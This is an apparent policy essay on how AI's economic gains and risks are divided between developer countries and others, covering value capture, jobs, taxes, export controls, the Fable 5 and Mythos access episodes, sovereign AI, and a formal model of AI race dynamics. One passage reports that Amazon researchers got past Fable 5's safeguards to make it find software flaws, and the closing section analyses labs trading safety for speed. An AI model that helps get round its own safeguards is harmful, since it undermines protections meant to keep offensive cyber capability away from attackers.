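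If AI follows this pattern, a country's income depends little on whether it develops the AI itself. Suppose American developers create AI worth $1 trillion a year to the world. They would keep $22 billion. A country with no developers that received a quarter of the remaining benefits would gain about $245 billion, about 11 times what the developers would keep.

*How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses the same estimate to defend high profits, which it says pay for further innovation. A small share of the benefit could therefore be more valuable to a country, since the profits might help its companies lead in the next innovations too. But if those companies again kept only about 2 per cent of the benefit, most of it would still go to other people.

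Early evidence on AI also shows large gains for users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey that asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up all generative AI tools for a month. The average among users was $125, or about $172 billion a year nationwide. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value.

Investors may still be right to expect large profits, but high share prices are poor evidence that they are. Nordhaus calculated that the roughly $6 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would have been justified if, for example, productivity growth in their sector had tripled from 5 to 15 per cent a year and the companies had kept 90 per cent of the gains.

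### Why AI could be different

Nordhaus's figure is an average over many industries, but frontier AI has unusually few suppliers. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can provide, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A company with more demand than it can meet can charge more.

High fixed costs also keep competitors out, because few companies or countries can raise the money needed. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, and that the whole American building programme will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032.

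But high fixed costs don't guarantee high profits. The owner of a finished data centre would rather rent it out cheaply than leave it idle, so overbuilding can lead to a price war. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its latest models to win customers, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Rivals also catch up quickly. If a Chinese model can do the same work seven months later, the extra profit from any one capability may shrink much faster than the 20 per cent a year that Nordhaus estimated. A leader can keep charging high prices only if it keeps releasing better models.

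The most important difference between AI and earlier software may be that AI can replace a worker directly. The makers of a spreadsheet program had to price it against other software, but a developer whose model does an entire job can price it against a salary. Wages are the largest part of national income in most rich countries, so even a small share of them would be a very large sum. That money could also go from workers in one country to a company in another.

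### One job and two models

In a hypothetical example, a company outside the United States and China dismisses an administrator it pays $50,000 a year because a $10,000 subscription to an American model can do the same work. The government there taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 25 per cent.

The administrator loses $50,000 a year, the company saves $40,000, and the foreign supplier receives a $10,000 fee. The country is $10,000 a year poorer until the administrator finds other work. If the new job pays $35,000, the country is $25,000 a year better off than it was at the start. It breaks even if the job pays $10,000, so the national result depends much more on the administrator's next job than on the fee.

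If competitors buy the same subscription, the company will probably have to cut its prices, and its customers will get the $40,000. That gain stays in the country only if the customers live there. The government does worse in this case, because it loses $15,000 in tax on the salary and collects nothing extra on profits.

On the American side, the developer has to pay suppliers out of the $10,000. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 58 per cent of its revenue. At that rate they would take $5,800. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports a Reuters calculation that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales they handled in 2025. If the company bought its subscription through a cloud provider, that provider might therefore keep another $1,600.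 That would leave $2,600 for researchers, other staff and any profit.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, was 15 per cent. On a $10,000 subscription, that would be a profit of $1,500, from which the US government would collect $315 in federal corporate tax at 21 per cent. The profit is 3 per cent of the salary that the subscription replaced, close to Nordhaus's figure, but this share depends on the invented price. If a developer without serious rivals could charge $30,000 for the same service at the same cost, its profit would be $21,500, or 43 per cent of the salary.

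Suppose the company instead downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in a local data centre for $2,000 a year. Half of this pays for imported chips, and the other half is income for local people and businesses, taxed at 25 per cent. The table compares the annual changes in the company's country before the administrator finds another job.

| Annual change | American subscription | Chinese open-weight model |
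|---|---|---|
| Administrator's wages | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Company's saving | +$40,000 | +$48,000 |
| Local data-centre income | 0 | +$1,000 |
| National income | −$10,000 | −$1,000 |
| Tax revenue if the company keeps the saving | −$5,000 | −$2,750 |
| Tax revenue if customers get the saving | −$15,000 | −$14,750 |

The cheap model keeps more money in the country but doesn't help the administrator. It may also put more people out of work, because an employer in a poorer country who wouldn't replace a clerk earning $6,000 a year with a $10,000 subscription might do so with a $2,000 model.

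The Chinese developer receives nothing from this company, so China could supply much of the world's AI and earn little from it directly. Other Chinese companies may earn more. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* attributes part of DeepSeek's growing popularity in Africa to partnerships with firms such as Huawei, which sells equipment. A developer may also give a model away to win users, then charge for later versions. Business Standard warns that once a product has become the standard, using a different one is hard to justify.

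Free models also limit what American developers can charge. The company in the example will pay $10,000 only if the American model is worth at least $8,000 a year more to it than the Chinese one, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes. Countries without frontier developers therefore benefit financially from close competition between American and Chinese suppliers. A long lead for either side could raise the prices these countries pay, even if the leader never threatened to withdraw its service.

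### Why high revenue need not make a country rich

Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity it had rented at short notice. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. Some investors hold notes that they can convert into Anthropic shares. When the company's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for Anthropic.

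OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. Its revenue isn't fully comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

Much of the revenue goes to suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future computing and infrastructure, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, sell its models and own part of the company, so they can profit from Claude even in quarters when Anthropic doesn't.

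Domestic sales also add less to national income than it seems. When an American law firm pays Anthropic, money moves from one American company to another, and the country gains only if the law firm gets more done. Foreign sales bring in money from abroad, but the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025. If a third of its sales in the third quarter of 2026 came from abroad, that would be about $23 billion a year, or 0.07 per cent of American GDP, before subtracting the cost of imported chips.

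Much of the use, meanwhile, is abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic said that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Consumers account for only a small part of the company's revenue, but many of them pay little or nothing for something they value.

Investment figures can mislead in the same way. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into those in China. Stanford HAI cautions that the Chinese figure understates the country's spending, because state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In both countries, investors hope to earn this money back, and the companies can spend it on foreign goods.

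Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States with how it would have been without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Furman estimates that the boom raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of rising share prices on spending.

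Furman assumed that 75 per cent of the extra spending was on imports, and says that trade data suggest the share may be higher. He deliberately left out any productivity gains from using AI, so his estimate covers the effect of building data centres, not what AI will eventually add. He sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

Some of the biggest winners so far are countries that make the hardware. Taiwan has gained a great deal from American AI without having a leading developer of its own. *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, a Wall Street Journal column in the Hindustan Times, reports that Taiwan's trade surplus has reached 24 per cent of its GDP. It also cites an estimate that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 after subtracting imports.

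The gains also do not spread evenly within the developer's country. California received more than 75 per cent of American private AI investment in 2025, while more than half of the states received less than $100 million each. Shareholders can also live abroad. If ByteDance led the world in AI, international investors would have a claim to more than half of its profits.

### Whether using AI matters more than inventing it

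Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain most from a major technology by spreading it through their whole economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he applies this to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which improve work in many industries.

One of Ding's examples is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the new chemical industry but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts across many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, which put computers to wider use. On this view, a government that wants AI to make its country richer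 should worry more about training people to use good models than about having the best one.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI tool in a given period. The table combines its figures for 2025 and 2026. The latest figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026) and, for the United Arab Emirates, The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026).

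| Percentage using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

The United States ranked 21st in AI adoption in the second quarter of 2026, although its companies build the best models. South Korea started slightly behind the United States and is now well ahead. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that Microsoft attributes this partly to models' better performance in Korean. On South Korea's college entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 points, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Koreans therefore benefited from progress at an American company. In the Emirates, the government has pushed AI into offices and schools, and aims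 to have AI agents deliver half of federal services within two years.

These figures support Ding's claim that the country that invents a technology need not be the one that uses it most. They don't test his more important claim, that wide use brings economic leadership, because they count anyone who has used an AI tool, even if that use had little economic effect. The higher rate of AI use in countries with higher GDP per person doesn't show this either, because those countries were rich before they had AI.

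The data on China are especially weak. Microsoft put AI use there at 16.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, just below the world average. But its estimates rely mainly on Windows computers and Microsoft products, and it lacked consolidated data for China, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). China looks stronger on other measures. It installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and the share of organisations using AI in Greater China rose by 13 percentage points in 2025. If AI's largest gains come from factories, a count of chatbot users could badly understate China's position.

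Productivity would be a better test, but it doesn't yet settle the argument. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of how much the American economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, adjusted for how intensively they are used. It grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. America's lead in inventing AI had not produced a general productivity boom by then, but this year's strongest models had not yet come out, and past technologies often took decades to raise productivity.

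Those delays are central to Ding's argument. Companies had to rebuild factories and train engineers before electricity made them much more productive, so countries with the right skills gained an advantage. AI agents might do much of the equivalent work for AI, for example by rewriting a company's old software and teaching its staff. Adoption would then be easier everywhere. Computing power and access to the best models would be scarce, so it would matter more which country developed the models. For now, Ding's view fits the evidence better, since Koreans and Emiratis can buy much the same models as Americans.

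### What happens to displaced workers

So far, AI seems to have affected young workers most. According to Stanford HAI, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024. Overall employment data do not yet show large-scale job losses, but a third of organisations surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year.

China and the United States treat workers replaced by AI differently. In 2026, Chinese courts ruled against employers that had dismissed workers to replace them with AI, and the government publicised the rulings. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone because software is cheaper. Federal law requires 60 days' notice of some large layoffs, but doesn't require the employer to find the worker another job.

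If the company in the example had to keep its administrator, the subscription would add $10,000 to its costs instead of saving $40,000. The company would buy it only if AI made the administrator, or somebody else, at least $10,000 a year more productive. Such a requirement would protect the worker's income and give employers a reason to use AI to help people rather than replace them. It would also slow adoption and reduce developers' revenue, which a government that put winning the AI race above everything else would be unlikely to accept.

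The protection has gaps. An employer can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, which would mostly harm young people, as already seems to be happening in American software. A new company with no staff can use AI from the start and undercut an older one that has to keep its employees. Court rulings help only workers who know their rights and can afford a dispute.

These protections depend on where people work, not on which country built the AI. A company in Brazil must follow Brazilian labour law whether it uses DeepSeek or Claude, so Brazilian workers wouldn't gain Chinese protections if China led in AI, or lose their own if the United States did. The developer's country may, however, get extra tax revenue, which it could use to retrain or compensate people. Other countries will have to fund this from other sources.

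### Sharing and taxing the profits across borders

Governments can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if it has an office or another taxable presence in their country, and a developer can sell subscriptions online without one. Many countries charge value-added tax on digital services, but businesses can generally claim it back, so the government in the example would collect little or nothing on the $10,000 subscription.

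One solution is to tax revenue instead of profit. Canada planned a 3 per cent tax on some of the revenue of large digital companies, and a similar tax on AI subscriptions would raise $300 from the subscription in the example. It would raise money even while developers were making losses, but they might raise their prices to cover it. Other governments may also retaliate. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

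Another approach is to let customers' countries tax part of a company's worldwide profit. More than 130 countries agreed on the outline of such a system in 2021. For the largest multinationals, it would divide a quarter of any profit above 10 per cent of revenue among the countries where they make their sales. At a 15 per cent margin, the government in the example could tax $125 of the developer's profit and collect about $31. In a loss-making quarter, the government would get nothing. The treaty has never taken effect, and Trump disowned the wider agreement in January 2025.

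*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies voluntarily promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these ever exceed a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's output, which today would be over $1 trillion a year. Companies might agree because the promise costs them almost nothing now. But the developer's home government could tax the money first or forbid the company to send it abroad, so the scheme would still depend on the developer's home country.

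Governments can also buy shares in AI companies, which gives them a claim on profits without a tax treaty. For example, MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helped launch Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States, in January 2025. However, shares are least affordable for the countries that most need the money.

Most governments can collect the largest amount at home. The government in the example could collect $10,000 from its own company's higher profits, compared with $31 from the developer under the 2021 plan. If the company passes the saving on to customers, the government would need to raise the money another way, such as by taxing what those customers buy. It can impose either tax without approval from Washington or Beijing, and these taxes work equally well when the model is free and its developer has no income to tax.

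## What origin means for countries that depend on foreign AI

Most countries build no frontier model, so their access depends on decisions by foreign companies and governments. On 12 June 2026, people everywhere lost access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, three days after its release, because the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreigners. A government can tax what its companies save by using AI, but only while those companies can still use it.

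### What a supplier or its government can do

A supplier can refuse a customer from the start. Anthropic does not serve majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China. These refusals are aimed at China but also affect other countries. If a Malaysian software company sells a 51 per cent stake to a company in Shenzhen, it loses access to Claude, so Malaysia may have to choose between Chinese investment and American AI for some of its companies.

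A supplier can also withdraw a service that a customer already relies on. In July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had imposed none, and Nayara had paid for its licences. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

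Smaller changes can have a similar effect. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A hospital whose rules require immediate deletion would have to change its rules or do without the model. Suppliers can also raise prices, which matters most to customers with no alternative.

The laws of an AI supplier's home country can apply to its foreign customers' data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows US warrants to cover data that American companies store abroad. In May 2025, a New York judge hearing a newspaper's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, including those of many people outside the United States. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. OpenAI could contest its order in public, whereas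 a foreign customer would have little hope of challenging a demand under the Chinese law in a Chinese court.

### Who got Claude Mythos outside the United States

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it completed expert-level security tasks more than 70 per cent of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing. In May, Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reported that they were mostly American companies, such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase.

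The British institute was the only foreign body with access to the model in the first weeks, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*. The article also cites reports that the Trump administration opposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, and that Anthropic told the European Commission to seek Washington's permission first. If those reports are right, European officials had to persuade both a company and a foreign government before they could examine a model that might be used against their own networks.

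At the start of June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of the countries. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

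Anthropic reasonably chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners found over 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing a flaw in a widely used browser or cloud service also makes users in Lagos safer. But the programme does much less for software that only one country uses, such as a Nigerian tax office's custom system.

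Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was meant for everyone. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either one, even inside the United States. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the order to a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for all users. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

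The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get elsewhere. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

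Fable's users lost access for 19 days, but some foreign institutions waited much longer for Mythos. A group of American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited into Glasswing, but Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the agency learned in June that access was no longer possible. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get.

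Britain's better access didn't last either. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes the first time a developer withheld a major model from the British institute before launch while giving it to comparable American bodies. Anthropic hasn't explained why. This could be a one-off, since OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release days earlier. Still, because the institute depends on voluntary access, developers can withhold their models without breaking any rule.

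### Chips and the American export programme

While restricting some models, the US government has been trying to sell more American AI abroad. Its export programme, which began taking applications in April 2026, promotes packages offered jointly by groups of companies. Each package must cover five layers: chips and data centres, data, models, security, and applications. An official quoted by the International Trade Administration (2026), which runs the programme, said the aim is for the world's AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values".

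The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the conditions. Normally, at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value must come from the United States, and Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model from any other country except China can qualify if an American company adapts and supports it. Chinese-controlled firms can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. Companies from the buying country can supply the chips or the model only in exceptional cases, and only for that country. Under that exception, a French model could be part of a package for France but not one for Senegal.

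These conditions apply only to the package, so a buyer could still run a Chinese model on other machines. Companies in the programme may receive faster licence reviews, help with financing and diplomatic support, but the government does not guarantee any of these benefits or the export licence itself, so a ministry that chooses an approved package could still fail to get the chips.

Companies submitted 78 applications, and in November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A second route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular deal. These groups can supply just the layers the buyer wants, which should suit countries that already have data centres or want to use their own software. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June, in *It’s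 Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the government might approve deals that companies would have made anyway. In that case the programme would change little for buyers.

New American rules that took effect in the same month require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that the chips will end up serving China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. An Indonesian company building a data centre near Jakarta therefore needs a licence, while an American company building one there may not. This also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

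The rule can also affect chips already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre anywhere starts providing more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner needs American permission. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which score about 15,800 each. That is a small part of a large data centre, so a Malaysian owner who built one for Chinese customers may have to find other customers.

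For most countries, though, the new rule is less strict than the one it formally replaced. The Biden administration had planned to require licences for advanced chips worldwide and to control the weights of some models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the government has now dropped both plans. But the government can add countries to the new list, and the June letter shows that it can restrict a model without a general rule on models.

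### What a downloaded model protects against

Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, so copies of Moonshot's published models would keep working even if the company closed or Beijing forbade it to deal with foreigners. A ministry that runs one on its own computers also keeps its data away from the supplier and the courts in the supplier's country. These advantages help explain the popularity of Chinese open models. Kumari reports that they made up 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a larger share than American models had.

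Running a large model still takes hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2, published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters takes seven chips, and running the model takes additional memory. One server with eight chips could serve an office, but a service for a whole country would need thousands of chips, mostly of a kind that the US government can refuse to license for export. A government that already has the chips can keep using them, though replacements and spare parts may be harder to get.

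The legal right to use a model can also depend on where the user is. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, and people in Europe could obtain them, but companies based in the European Union had no right under Meta's terms to use the model directly, apparently because of European regulation. A bank in Paris, for example, couldn't lawfully build a product on it.

The biggest weakness of a downloaded model is that it stops improving. Users can post-train it on local material, but they can't turn it into next year's frontier model. Chinese developers have already begun withholding some of their best models from download. Alibaba published most of its earlier Qwen models, but in September 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max, then its largest, only as an online service. ByteDance sells its main models the same way. The commercial reason is that downloads earn a developer nothing.

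If the other Chinese developers did the same, countries that rely on their open models would keep what they had downloaded but fall further behind each month. The House Homeland Security Committee sees free models as a way to create dependence, and closing them once customers were used to them would fit that view. However, this dependence is milder than relying on an online service, because customers keep a working model and have time to choose another. Fable's users lost theirs the same evening.

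### What more independence costs

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean anything from training a frontier model to owning the building where a foreign one runs. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive. India's national AI programme, approved in March 2024, has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 12 days. India has used part of the money to rent chips cheaply to local developers and to support models for Indian languages. That is a sensible use of a small budget, but it won't produce a rival to the leading American models.

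The European Union announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That is roughly half of what Van Nieuwerburgh estimates a single one-gigawatt American campus would cost. Europe has a serious developer, France's Mistral, and its governments would control who used the new data centres. But most of the chips would come from Nvidia, so the United States could still block sales of the next generation.

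The Gulf states have more money to spend per person. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle to operate. The project gives the Emirates computing power, and it gives them some influence because American companies want the capacity. It doesn't make them independent, because the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent there, except in deals between approved companies.

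Another approach is to use both American and Chinese suppliers. A bank might use an American model for difficult work and keep a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers in case it loses access to the American one. It would have to test both and pay staff to maintain them, but this costs far less than training a model. The main risk is political. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. A country can more easily use both suppliers for ordinary software than for data centres, where the US government looks closely at who else is a customer.

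Middle powers could also build advanced AI together. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea have a combined annual output of roughly $30 trillion, so they could afford several $41 billion campuses, each costing about 0.14 per cent of one year's output. It would be harder to agree on where to put them, whose companies would benefit, and who could order a shutdown. European countries have shared the cost of supercomputers through EuroHPC since 2018, but sharing machines for scientists is easier than running a company that must keep up with OpenAI.

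Such a group would also have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need. If Washington cut off their access to AI, these countries could threaten to withhold equipment. Carrying out the threat would hurt their own companies, which depend on American customers and technology, but making it might discourage a careless cut-off. Countries without such industries, including most of Africa, would gain from a joint project only if its members chose to share the results.

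### Whom people trust with AI

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, but this varied widely, with 89 per cent doing so in India and 22 per cent in Greece.

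These figures suggest that many people would prefer the United States to China if they had to choose, but that a majority in a typical country trusts neither. The question was about regulation, so the results don't show whose models people would rather use. Someone may trust the EU to regulate AI and still want an American chatbot. Pew also asked before the events of June 2026. Those events could have lowered trust in the United States among people who lost access, or made no difference to people who had never heard of Fable.

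### Whether the number of suppliers matters more than the leader

*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how developers build and test AI. Countries in that position may see having many suppliers as more important than having the right country in the lead. A customer with several good options can leave a supplier that raises its prices or changes its terms, and a government has less power when it threatens to cut off a service that the customer can replace.

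But suppliers under the same government can fail together. Suppose a ministry uses two models, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If half of each model's risk comes from a government order that would stop both, the chance rises to about 2.6 per cent, ten times as high. Something close to this happened in June 2026. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that while Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. Older models from both companies stayed available, but a customer that wanted the newest ones gained little from having two American suppliers.

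A country is better protected with one American and one Chinese supplier than with two American ones, provided that both are good enough for the job. Whether they are depends on how far one is ahead. A country that loses its American model can do most of the same work with a Chinese one that is seven months behind, but a model two years behind might be too weak for the work that matters most. An American threat to withdraw access would then be much more serious, as would a Chinese threat if China were two years ahead. China has used its control of supplies before. In April 2025 it restricted rare-earth exports, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production.

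For some countries, which country leads matters more than how many suppliers there are. Taiwan could hardly rely on a Chinese model for its public services, and Iran can't rely on an American one. Countries in a dispute with either the United States or China effectively have one fewer supplier. But a Kenyan or Brazilian government on tolerable terms with both has more to fear from a long lead by either country than from a short lead by the one it likes less. A capable third supplier would also help, as would at least one developer near the frontier that kept publishing its model weights.

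## Whether competition between countries makes AI less safe

Close competition between American and Chinese developers gives other countries a choice of suppliers, but it may make the developers less careful. A company that expects a rival to overtake it next month has a reason to skip a month of testing. Researchers call this pressure to give up caution for speed "race dynamics". If the pressure is strong enough, people who insist that a particular country must win could be making AI more dangerous.

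### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

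Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower will therefore overtake if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

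The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower can then get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind or 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it gains nothing from the extra risk. The table gives the leader's safety level for other values.

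| Leader's advantage | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent when enmity is at its highest, 50 per cent when enmity is 0.4, and zero when it is 0.2 or below. A larger lead or lower enmity makes the race safer. Anthropic and other supporters of a large American lead can cite the effect of the lead, and people who want the two countries to trust each other more can cite the effect of enmity.

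Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. The leader would rather win than lose, however it feels about its rival. So while the United States is ahead, the danger depends more on how much China fears an American victory than on how much the United States fears a Chinese one. Amodei's entente strategy, which aims for military superiority, could increase both the American lead and China's fear. If it raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and Chinese enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety would still be 0.5.

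None of this shows that people are wrong to think it matters which country builds the most advanced AI. If a rival's victory really would be terrible, high enmity is justified, even though it creates extra danger. But exaggerating how bad that victory would be creates the same danger without that justification.

The model also gives the risk when the size of the lead is not yet known. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average lead in a two-team race is one-third and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 42 per cent. With five teams, the top two are usually closer together, and the chance is 83 per cent when enmity is 1. If four of the five were American and one was Chinese, removing the Chinese team would lower the risk only to 80 per cent.

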